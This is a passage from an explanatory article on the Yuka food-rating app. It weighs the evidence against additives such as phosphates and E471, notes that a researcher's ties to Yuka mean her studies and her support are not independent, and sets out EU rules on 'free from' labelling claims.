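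The evidence against the additives is uneven. Seven of the products contain phosphates, and EFSA's finding about children supports the criticism of these. Five contain mono- and diglycerides of fatty acids (E471), a common emulsifier. In two French studies, people who consumed a lot of it had a 7% higher risk of cardiovascular disease and a 15% higher risk of cancer. Mon Guide Finance rightly adds that these statistical associations don't prove that the emulsifier was the cause. Touvier, who co-wrote the white paper with Yuka, was the senior researcher on both studies. Her support for the company and the evidence on E471 are therefore not independent reasons to believe its ratings, although her role doesn't make the studies wrong.

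All the additives are legal, and the EU has no specific rule on "free from" claims about additives. The general ban on misleading food information applies, but the authorities would have to show that a literally true claim breaches it, which the 2018 experiment would help them do.

Yuka has probably contributed to the demand that these brands exploit, since it has taught millions of people to look for additives. A brand that removes a colouring and announces it on the front of the packet is responding to the same worry that leads people to install the app. But claims on the packet don't affect the score. The madeleines can't get more than 49 points as long as they contain an additive that Yuka rates red, and a shopper who scans them can find the other five additives on the next screen.
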